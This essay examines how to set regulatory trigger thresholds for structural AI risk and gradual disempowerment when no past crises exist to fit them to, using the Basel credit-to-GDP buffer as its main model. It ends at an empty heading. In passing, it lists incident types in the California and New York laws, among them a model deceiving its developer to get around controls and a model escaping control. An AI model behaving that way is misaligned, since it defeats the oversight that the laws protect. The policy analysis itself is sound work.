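# Calibrating regulatory thresholds without a history of crises to learn from

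## What a trigger level is and why structural AI risk has no crises to fit it to

A trigger level, or threshold, is the value of an indicator at which a rule requires or prompts a specified action. An indicator is a quantity that people measure because they think it rises or falls before harm occurs. Calibration means choosing the threshold's value. In bank regulation, for example, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The buffer is extra capital that banks must hold when risk builds up across the whole financial system, and that regulators let them use in a crisis. The Committee could choose the buffer's trigger level by checking an indicator against dozens of past banking crises.

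The buffer is a macroprudential measure, meaning it protects the financial system as a whole rather than individual banks. Some researchers want similar measures for AI. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI policy today resembles bank regulation before 2008 because it focuses on individual models and releases and has few tools for risk that builds up across the sector. Society's growing dependence on AI is one such risk. Safeguards against it would also need trigger levels, but nobody can set them the way the Basel Committee did because no crisis of dependence has happened.

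### The parts of a trigger rule

A usable trigger rule has five parts. The first three are an indicator, a level, and an action to take when the indicator crosses that level. The fourth is enough lead time between the crossing and the harm for the action to work, since banks cannot raise capital overnight and a hospital cannot train radiologists in a month. The fifth is a way to undo the action once the danger passes or the warning proves wrong.

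Some AI companies already allow for lead time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, quotes Google DeepMind's plan for an "alert threshold" that signals when a model may reach a dangerous capability before the company next runs its tests. Mehta argues that requirements are more likely to survive a change of government if they visibly relax in calm periods than if they only tighten. Mehta also notes a hard limit on the comparison with banks. A central bank can inject money into the system when capital buffers fail, but no equivalent rescue exists if a misaligned AI system spreads. The same seems true of lost skills, since no institution keeps a reserve of trained people to lend out. Acting in time therefore matters more with AI than with banks.

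A threshold can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a crisis that occurs without the indicator having crossed the threshold. A false alarm is a crossing that no crisis follows. (The Basel papers call a miss a type 1 error and a false alarm a type 2 error, the reverse of the numbering that most readers will know from statistics.)

| | A crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator crosses the threshold | Correct warning (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
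| The indicator does not cross it | Miss (*c*) | Correct silence (*d*) |

The letters stand for the number of cases in each cell. The miss rate is *c* / (*a* + *c*), the share of crises that came without warning, and the false alarm rate is *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of crisis-free periods in which the alarm went off. Changing the threshold to lower one rate usually raises the other, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

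With no crises on record, *a* and *c* are both zero, and the miss rate is zero divided by zero. The data therefore provide no evidence against a lax threshold. Any level that the indicator has never reached has produced no false alarms and no misses, and a level ten times as lax would have the same record.

### What structural AI risk and gradual disempowerment are

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes institutions, markets and dependence, not from one model's failure or misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, describes it as harm that neither humans nor AI intend, with causes spread over a long enough period that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract them. The agenda excludes these risks because a single technical solution is unlikely and because people may need a broad political discussion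 to decide what would count as a solution.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential account of how this could end badly. It starts from the observation that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep those people content. This need for human participation is an implicit control that nobody designed, and it operates alongside explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice.

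If AI replaces human labour and judgement step by step, the implicit control weakens even when each step makes sense to whoever takes it. The explicit controls may weaken too. Losses in one area also add to losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and law. Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual disempowerment, a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. They distinguish a relative form, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems while perhaps growing richer, from an absolute form, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

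*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, a rising indicator may level off after crossing a threshold, and the threshold will have given a false alarm.

A threshold has to warn of a crisis, and "crisis" could mean two things here. One is the sudden loss of an AI system that does work people can no longer do themselves. Suppose a country's hospitals use AI to read nearly all their scans, stop training radiologists, and then lose the system to a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy. That event would have a date and a count of victims, as a bank run has a date and a count of losses.

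"Crisis" could also mean a slow decline with no date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a state in which elections still take place and ministers still sign documents, but people can no longer change the course of events. No particular day marks the loss of influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two meanings by describing how small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. On that view, the critical event is the last stage, and a regulator would want to monitor resilience well before it.

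### What a regulator could watch

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major decisions that AI makes. They acknowledge that reference points for judging the values of these measures are lacking, and they list where any tipping points lie as an open question. The table lists four candidate measures and pairs them with safeguards. The pairings are illustrative, since no government has adopted such a rule.

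| Indicator | Who measures it today | Safeguard it might trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a task done without human review | AI companies, in part, from their own traffic | Mandatory human sign-off, or audits of a sample of decisions |
| Labour's share of income | Statistical agencies | Tax or transfer changes that keep income flowing to people |
| Time needed to restore human operation | No regular public source | Retained staff, manual fallback systems, regular drills |
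| Market concentration, as reliance on the same few models | No regular public source | A second supplier, a cap on reliance, or a surcharge |

Labour's share has by far the longest history. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% of US nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level in a series that begins in 1947. The Bureau's earlier notice, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, gives a lower figure for the previous quarter, so the Bureau must have since revised that figure upward. A trigger set to fire below 52.9% would have fired on the original figure but not on the revised one. The share began a long fall around 2000, well before current AI, so a record low does not by itself show that AI is responsible.

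The best data on human review come from a company, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents that run on its Claude models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

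Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A regulator whose threshold counted only approvals might mistake that shift for a decline in oversight. The data are also a poor guide to how lenders or benefit offices work, because they cover a single provider, Claude itself classified them, and nearly half of the tool calls were in software engineering.

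*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes two better measures for software operations, the fraction of actions that AI initiates and the rate at which humans override them. It warns that human review can become nominal. An official who signs everything would still count as a human in the loop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes a broader record of how far autonomous agents have spread into critical workflows, but only "where feasible".

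The time needed to restore human operation is the indicator closest to a sudden failure, but for now it exists mostly in models. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which human skill drops sharply once AI capability passes a critical level. In that model, a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. This result follows from the model's equations, and nobody has observed it.

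*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a related idea, a point beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost capacity by normal means. It assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year, but the research it cites in support includes a finding that people who rely on AI lose 10 to 15% of their skill per month. A loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% in a year, nine times the assumed rate, and the paper's sensitivity tests stop at 15% a year. Individual skill and institutional capacity may well decay at different speeds, but if they do, the monthly figure is weak support for the annual one. Direct measurement would be better and looks possible. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" to maintain human skills, and an organisation that switched off its AI for a day as a drill could also measure how long it took to recover.

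Financial regulation provides criteria for judging concentration in AI, but no measurements of it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that financial regulators already identify critical suppliers by how much they matter, how easily clients could replace them and how many clients rely on them. A model that many firms share fits those criteria, and the paper proposes caps and surcharges to address this. Mehta lists the links a regulator would have to track between AI developers, such as common base models, cloud providers and training data, and says that measurements like those in banking "do not yet exist". Bank supervisors needed decades of compulsory reporting to produce theirs.

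Researchers have also begun to measure disempowerment in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first systematic large-scale study of this in real conversations with AI assistants, found people who appeared to follow AI-written scripts word for word in personal decisions. The potential for disempowerment rose over time in user feedback data, but the study could not establish why. How such cases would add up to a society's loss of influence is a separate, open question.

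### The thresholds that AI policy already has

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny, such as the 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the EU's AI Act. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold is a maximum likelihood for a harm of a given severity, such as the one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours in US aviation guidance.

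Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of these but too dependent on unreliable estimates, so for now they would use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. They address harm from single models, as do nearly all AI thresholds in force. Even Mehta proposes computing measures for each model and then adding them up, and the proposal covers only systems that AI developers use internally.

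Compute and capability thresholds are poorly suited to structural risk, because a model has the same training compute and the same abilities whether ten firms depend on it or ten million. A risk threshold is better suited in form. A government could, for instance, declare the highest yearly chance it will tolerate of a week without working payments. But it would need a record of past crises, which doesn't exist, to know whether the actual chance was above that limit.

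### Why the record is empty

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, says that the structural risks of agents are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. There are three possible reasons for this, each with a different remedy.

The technology is new. Anthropic's figures on agents, for example, cover only late 2025 and early 2026. Waiting for more data would not be enough, because AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, as Mehta notes, while credit cycles last years. After two decades of collection, most of the data would describe systems that nobody used any more.

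The harm may also be gradual, and a quiet year is evidence of safety only if harm would have become visible within that year. Analysts filling in the table of misses and false alarms would put every quiet year under "no crisis follows", even if the decline had already begun. They would then count some correct warnings as false alarms, and the fitted threshold would be too lax. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this worry about armed forces, where small decreases in human control might escape notice until people had already ceded authority. It adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

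Without that definition, analysts have no agreed outcome to label as a crisis, so they could not identify the crisis years even in a complete history. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but offers it only as shorthand and says that any assessment involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Few people mind that most adults no longer do long division by hand, but many would mind if judges no longer wrote their own rulings. Measurement cannot settle where between those cases a loss of ability becomes a loss of control.

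Sudden crises avoid most of this difficulty. People would recognise a week without payments or hospital scans, so that part of the record is empty mainly because the technology is young. For slow decline, the record could stay empty however long anyone waited. Smaller incidents might fill some of the gap, but they could also mislead regulators. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* presents a model of attacks on the financial system in which the incidents observers see come from attackers who steer away from the systemic target, so a rule fitted to those incidents misjudges the rare disaster. The Basel Committee could learn from past crises which readings tend to come before harm, and how long before. Regulators of structural AI risk need a substitute for that record.

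## How the Basel capital buffer guide was fitted to past banking crises

An annex to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) shows how to calculate a suggested buffer size from two ordinary statistics, credit and GDP. The Committee based the trigger levels on a table of 24 past crises. It expects national authorities to calculate and disclose this figure, but they may set a different buffer if they explain why.

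### From credit figures to a capital requirement

The calculation starts by dividing credit by GDP. Credit means everything that households and non-financial firms owe, whether to domestic banks, foreign banks or bondholders. The definition is this broad because a bank can suffer when a credit boom ends even if other lenders financed it. The Committee left out government debt because it tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, which makes the credit cycle harder to see.

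The ratio tends to drift upward over the decades as a country's financial system develops, so a fixed level such as 150% of GDP would make a poor threshold. The Committee therefore estimates the ratio's long-term trend and subtracts it. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − trend

The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through economic data. If *cₜ* is the ratio in quarter *t* and *μₜ* is its trend, the filter finds the trend values that minimise

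Σ (*cₜ* − *μₜ*)² + λ Σ [(*μₜ₊₁* − *μₜ*) − (*μₜ* − *μₜ₋₁*)]²

The first sum penalises gaps between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The smoothing parameter λ sets the weight on the second sum. When λ is zero, the trend equals the data, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists who study business cycles normally use 1,600 for quarterly data. The Committee used 400,000, which suits cycles about four times as long (the conversion multiplies 1,600 by four to the fourth power).

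The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for 2004 uses no data from after 2004. Analysts rerun the filter every quarter on the data so far and keep only the last point of the trend, so each estimate matches what an official could have known at the time.

The last step converts the gap into a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% from a gap of 10 points upward. In between it rises in a straight line:

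guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The Committee illustrates the gap with British data. The last column below applies the formula to its figures.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Guide (% of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
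| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

In the first quarter of 2006, for example, credit was £1,708 billion and GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3%. The trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 points and the guide was 2.5% × 4.2 / 8, or about 1.3%.

The guide first rose above zero three years before the crisis and reached its maximum one year before. Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, so a full year's notice based on the reading for the third quarter of 2006 would have ended in the quarter when the crisis began, and part of the buffer might have taken effect too late.

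The last row shows a different problem. In early 2009 GDP was falling while credit was still growing, so the gap kept widening. An official who followed the guide mechanically would have demanded the most capital just when banks needed to use it up. Because the gap is a poor signal of when to release the buffer, the Committee leaves that decision to officials' judgement.

### How the crisis table fixed the numbers 2 and 10

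The Basel Committee used past crises to choose both the indicator and its trigger levels. It compared the credit-to-GDP gap with GDP growth, credit growth, share and property prices, bank profits, bank losses and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay). Property prices rose ahead of crises but began falling well before the crises started, so a rule tied to them would have released the buffer too early.

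Credit spreads, the most instructive of the rejected candidates, performed well in the crisis of 2007–08. They were unusually low beforehand and jumped as soon as strains appeared. But in longer American data, a buffer based on them would have been larger around the 2001 recession than before the 2007–08 crisis. A committee with only one crisis to study could easily have picked the wrong indicator, and AI regulators would face the same danger after a first crisis of dependence.

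The Committee required the lower threshold, where the buffer starts, to be low enough for the gap to cross it at least two to three years before a crisis, so that banks could raise capital gradually. That threshold also had to be high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. The upper threshold, where the buffer reaches its maximum, had to be low enough for the gap to reach it before major crises, such as those in the United States in 2007 and Japan in the 1990s.

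The Committee then tabulated the gap for the five years before each of the 24 crises. It classed nine of them as very severe, nine as other domestic crises, and six as international, which came from banks' exposures abroad. It based these classes on two published histories of crises and "a small degree of judgement". The table below gives the average gap before eight of the 24.

| Crisis | Class | Third year before | Second year before | Last year before |
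|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom 2007 | Very severe | 2.9 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| United States 2007 | Very severe | 7.7 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Sweden 1991 | Very severe | 17.5 | 19.5 | 12.2 |
| Japan 1992 | Very severe | 11.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| South Africa 1989 | Other domestic | −1.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Switzerland 2007 | International | −4.8 | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| Germany 2007 | International | −7.4 | −7.6 | −11.2 |
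| Japan 2008 | International | −9.6 | −7.8 | −6.3 |

The British crisis had the most influence on both numbers. Of the nine very severe crises, it had the smallest gap in the third year before the crisis, at 2.9 points. Setting the lower threshold at 4 would have cut the British warning from three years to two, the bottom of the range the Committee wanted.

Among the countries that had very severe crises, Britain also had the smallest gap in the last year before the crisis, except for Japan, whose gap had peaked at about 12 several years earlier and then shrunk. With an upper threshold of 11, the British buffer would have been just below its maximum right before the crisis. The Committee writes that the upper threshold "has to be set to 10", but its criterion rules out only higher values, so 8 would also have met it.

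A lower threshold of 2, applied to the average gap in the third year before each crisis, flags all nine very severe crises in the table, seven of the nine other domestic ones and two of the six international ones. The result for the very severe crises is not independent evidence for the threshold, since the Committee chose the number to flag those crises.

The Committee also looked for unnecessary alarms. In most countries the gap stayed below 2 in normal times, but Germany would have had to build a buffer in the late 1990s, although no full crisis followed. Its banks came under severe strain soon afterwards, so the alarm was arguably justified. The Committee says a formal statistical exercise also supported the thresholds of 2 and 10, but it doesn't give the figures.

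### How often the gap is wrong

A year later, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, published fuller figures. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) assembled data on 36 countries and 49 crises, going back to 1960 where possible. They had enough credit data to test the gap on 36 of the crises.

In their test, every quarter in which the gap exceeds a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. An alarm is correct if a crisis begins within the next three years, and false otherwise. They use a three-year window because they believe an indicator can detect growing vulnerability but cannot date the crisis. They exclude the two years after a crisis begins, since a warning is pointless by then.

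They then compare thresholds by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught. In the letters used earlier for correct warnings (*a*), false alarms (*b*), misses (*c*) and correct silences (*d*), it is

noise-to-signal ratio = [*b* / (*b* + *d*)] / [*a* / (*a* + *c*)]

A ratio of 100% means that the alarm is no more informative than chance, and lower is better.

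| Threshold (points) | Crises caught | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 8 | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| 12 | 53% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 13% |

A threshold of 14 has the lowest ratio in the table but misses more than half of all crises, so few regulators would want a rule chosen by minimising the ratio alone. Drehmann and colleagues also required the threshold to catch at least two thirds of crises. The best threshold that meets this condition is 10, with a ratio of 16%. The best ratios were 40 to 60% for measures of output and above 70% for bank profits and losses.

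The data show how many missed crises and false alarms each threshold produces, but the two-thirds condition is a choice about how to weigh them. The authors say that policymakers' preferences between the two can't be observed, and that two thirds seemed a good compromise. They add that their main messages would survive a condition of 50% or 75%. That may be true of the gap's rank among indicators, but of the threshold values in the table, a 50% condition selects 12 and a 75% condition selects 6.

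The 16% ratio applies to the upper threshold, where the buffer is already at its maximum, and is not the share of alarms that are false. At the lower threshold of 2, where banks first have to raise capital, the ratio is 43% and the alarm is on in 38% of calm quarters.

Crises in the sample came about once every 20 to 25 years in each country. A 20-year cycle has 15 calm years, excluding the three years before the crisis and the two years after it. Roughly speaking, a threshold of 2 would sound the alarm for nearly six of those calm years, and a threshold of 10 for less than two. Drehmann and colleagues point out that some of those alarms would be early rather than wrong, because the gap often opens more than three years before a crisis.

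The headline figure also understates how hard early warning is. A threshold of 10 caught 61% of crises when only alarms in the final year before the crisis counted, and 47% when only those in the third year before it did. This is a good reason to have a lower threshold as well, but the longer lead time comes with many more false alarms.

The Committee tells authorities to measure all credit, but for most countries both calibration exercises had to use bank lending alone, because longer and broader series did not exist. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (2013) later used a new database to show that total credit predicts crises better than bank credit does. This supports the choice of indicator, but it doesn't show that 2 and 10, which were fitted mainly to bank credit, are the right levels for the broader measure.

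### Crises that the gap missed

The credit-to-GDP gap was negative before the German crisis of 2007 and the Japanese crisis of 2008, so no positive threshold could have signalled either. Germany's gap was more than 11 percentage points below zero in the final year before its crisis. German banks had lent heavily abroad, notably to American borrowers, which a measure of borrowing inside Germany could not capture.

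The Basel rules make each bank's buffer a weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends. A German bank with American loans would have needed extra capital because of the American credit boom. Drehmann and colleagues reconstructed such averages for six banking systems and found that they captured the German and Swiss troubles better than the domestic credit gap did. An AI indicator can likewise show little risk because it covers the wrong territory. A country could measure its own firms' use of AI closely and still miss its dependence on a foreign payments company that runs on AI.

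The statistics make the list of crises look more certain than it is. Experts still disagree about when banking crises began, even though crises leave failed banks and rescue bills behind. The Committee's table includes a crisis in Japan in 2008, but the list that Drehmann and colleagues used a year later does not. The American banking crisis around 1990 begins in the fourth quarter of 1988 in the Committee's table and in the second quarter of 1990 in the later list. Six quarters is half of the three-year window, so a change of date like this can turn a correct warning into a false alarm.

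### The dispute over the trend

The most persistent criticism is that the trend is unreliable when estimated in real time. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) calculated the American gap as officials would have seen it each quarter and compared it with the gap calculated from all the data up to 2010. The revisions were as large as the gap. They came mainly from the end of the trend line, where the filter has data on only one side, and little from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. When data for later quarters arrive, the line shifts, and a gap that looked large may shrink or vanish.

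They then asked what would have happened if officials had required buffers whenever the credit-to-GDP gap was in the top tenth of its history (their own trigger, not the Committee's 2 percentage points). Whichever method they used to estimate the trend, at most 40% of the quarters that would have triggered a buffer in real time still looked excessive in hindsight. Several methods would have triggered one between 2001 and 2003. By their highest estimate, a buffer imposed at the end of 2001 would have left American banks $58.8 billion short of capital and held back lending just after a recession.

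Drehmann and colleagues called this criticism misleading. They argued that officials can never have the later data and that the gap should be judged by whether it warns of crises, which Edge and Meisenzahl had not tested. When Drehmann and colleagues tested this, they found that full hindsight changed the trend but did not improve the warnings. The gap calculated with hindsight had a noise-to-signal ratio of 17% at its best qualifying threshold, against 16% for the real-time gap.

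Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) extended the defence in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They accepted that many of the criticisms had merit but thought others mistook the purpose of the buffer. One complaint was that the gap can rise when GDP falls, so a rule tied to it would raise capital requirements during recessions. They replied that the buffer is meant to protect banks from credit busts, not to steady the economy, and that the gap should inform officials' decisions without dictating them.

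*Measuring the Credit Gap* (Hamilton and Leff, 2020) showed that with λ at 400,000 and only a few decades of data, the trend is almost a straight line. For 34 of 42 countries, its tests rejected the hypothesis that credit fluctuates around such a line. The paper proposed a simpler indicator, the growth of the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous five years, which needs no filter. In tests that began in 1980, this indicator predicted crises almost as well as the credit gap, and in tests that began in 1995 it did slightly better.

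Hamilton and Leff also questioned the evidence for the gap. Researchers had adopted it partly because it correlated with crises in earlier data, so later studies that include those crises are not a clean test of it. The same problem affects the whole calibration. The indicator, the smoothing parameter and the two thresholds all came from looking at largely the same few dozen events, so each choice left less independent evidence for testing the others.

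Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, accepted the conceptual objections to the filter. They argued that without an agreed theory of excessive credit, any gap is only an indicator and should be judged by how well it predicts crises. They compared several versions on 41 economies and 27 crises. A statistical projection did slightly better than the Basel gap, adding about one quarter of correct signals every ten years. Officials could expect wrong signals for about three years in ten whichever version they followed.

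The critics seem right that the trend has no clear meaning, though the defenders also seem right that an alarm can work without one. But that defence requires past crises to test the alarm against. If two economists disagree about whether a rise in unreviewed AI decisions is above some sustainable trend, neither can settle the argument with the indicator's record, because it has none. An AI indicator therefore needs a stronger theoretical justification than bank regulators needed for theirs, which they could test against past crises.

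### Countries that borrow other countries' crises

Most countries have had two banking crises or fewer, as Drehmann and Tsatsaronis note, which makes it hard to judge an indicator for any single country. The Basel Committee therefore pooled crises across countries and gave every country the same thresholds of 2 and 10 percentage points, though each country keeps its own trend.

Three of those countries, Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan, have no crises in the list that Drehmann and colleagues used. The table of crises that the Committee used to justify the thresholds of 2 and 10 draws on fewer countries. It omits 11 of the 26 jurisdictions whose gaps the Committee charts year by year: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Turkey. Six of the 11, including Argentina and Indonesia, have crises in the later list, so absence from the table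 doesn't mean that a country's banks had always been safe.

The Committee had reasons to think that countries could borrow thresholds from one another. Its analysis found that a given threshold performed similarly across countries, and that the size of the gap was unrelated to income per head. But with so few crises per country, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Common thresholds also treat countries unequally. A gap of 2 percentage points equals a tenth of all credit where credit is 20% of GDP, but little more than 1% where credit is 160% of GDP.

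Later evidence suggests that data from other countries helps predict crises. Drehmann and Yetman fitted their projection to each economy separately and then to all of them together. Pooling the data raised the projection's average real-time score by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest this is because crises are rare. Predictions were less accurate for emerging economies than for advanced ones, so the pooled data seem to work better for some countries than for others.

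Canada can use thresholds fitted to past crises in Britain and Sweden because credit booms do similar damage in all three countries. Regulators of AI dependence could also pool evidence across countries once one of them had suffered a crisis, but they might learn less from it than the number of countries suggests. Nine of the Committee's 24 crises began in 2007 or 2008 and were largely parts of one global event. Similarly, if many countries rely on the same few AI models, a single failure could hit all of them at once, and 20 national crises would then provide little more evidence than one.

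## The view that evidence should come before binding thresholds

Economists still dispute the Basel thresholds after testing them on dozens of crises. A threshold for dependence on AI would have no past crises to be tested on, and some researchers conclude that governments should collect evidence now and attach binding consequences to a threshold later. Bommasani and 16 co-authors took this position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). In a passage that their critics Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The same 17 and three new co-authors wrote about the subject again in *Science* in 2025. Most of this debate concerns harm from single models, but the reasoning applies at least as well to structural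 risk.

### The case against an untested number

An untested threshold can give false assurance. Suppose a government let its benefit offices decide up to 60% of claims without human review. An office at 55% would seem safe, although the danger might start at 20%. According to the OECD's account of a discussion at the AI Action Summit, every threshold involves value judgements about how safe is safe enough, and putting a probability on risk can hide those judgements.

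The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) why such numbers are hard to justify. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable history, may fail in new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The brief is about single models, but structural risk consists almost entirely of these interactions with society.

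The Forum still calls thresholds essential and warns that decisions become more ad hoc without them. For now, it prefers capability thresholds, though these are poorly suited to structural risk.

People can also game a threshold. The benefit office could meet its limit with human review that exists in name only. Well-tested thresholds have this problem too, but bank regulators can discover it. If banks learned to hide credit growth, crises would start to occur at low readings of the credit gap. An AI regulator with no crises to check against might never notice that its threshold was being gamed.

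For the same reason, a mistaken number is hard to correct, and harder still once it is written into law. California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for large AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2027 a state department must review that definition every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### What California and New York collect

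People who want evidence first usually want governments to require reporting in the meantime. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for the state's governor. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, and SB 53 is an attempt to write them into law. The think tank Brookings describes the law as a way to build evidence for future regulation.

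SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both laws define the term in the same way. It covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
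- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control

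Neither law requires anyone to report structural harm. In the earlier example, a country's hospitals stop training radiologists and then lose the AI system that reads their scans. If the supplier goes bankrupt and patients die, nobody has to file a report, because the model did not malfunction. If attackers had tampered with the model's weights, the developer would have to report the deaths, provided the model was large enough for the law to apply. Even then, the report would concern the attack and would not need to mention how long the hospitals took to recover or how many radiologists they had left.

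The duty also falls on developers, who may not know how much their customers depend on them. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and outsiders will see only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Analysts could not use this information to fit a threshold, because they would need the indicator's values in the years before each incident. ARI, an advocacy group, adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

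Casper and colleagues' 15 policies for producing evidence include a more useful duty, which would require developers to monitor the uses and impacts of their models after release and report on them periodically. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union had such a rule in full. For structural risk, the best reports would probably come from hospitals, banks and public offices, which could record how often their AI systems fail and how long people take to resume the work.

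### What a record without crises proves

While regulators wait for better data, it is tempting to treat each quiet year as evidence of safety. A short calculation shows how little evidence it is. Suppose a crisis has the same chance *p* in every year and the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

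*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is roughly 3/*n*.

| Quiet years | Upper bound on the annual chance | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Widespread public use of AI chatbots began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, about four years ago. Four years without a crisis are compatible with an annual crisis risk as high as about 53%, because at that level about one in 20 four-year periods would still pass without one. The actual risk may be far lower, and the record fits a risk of zero even better, but the record alone is too short to rule out a very high risk. It would take 59 years without a crisis to show that AI crises happen less than once every 20 years, which is roughly the rate of banking crises in a single country.

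Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger as an example of how a record without accidents can mislead. Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and they say the earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the formula above, nine safe launches are compatible with a 28% chance of disaster on each launch.

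Changing technology weakens even this evidence. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, but if people depend more on AI each year, the early years reflect less dependence than there is today. If the annual chance of a crisis doubled every year, four quiet years would be compatible with an 87% chance of a crisis in the fourth year and would put no upper limit on the chance in the fifth. A quiet year with one model is also limited evidence about its successor. Counting quiet years in many countries helps only to the extent that their risks are independent.

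### Learning from near misses

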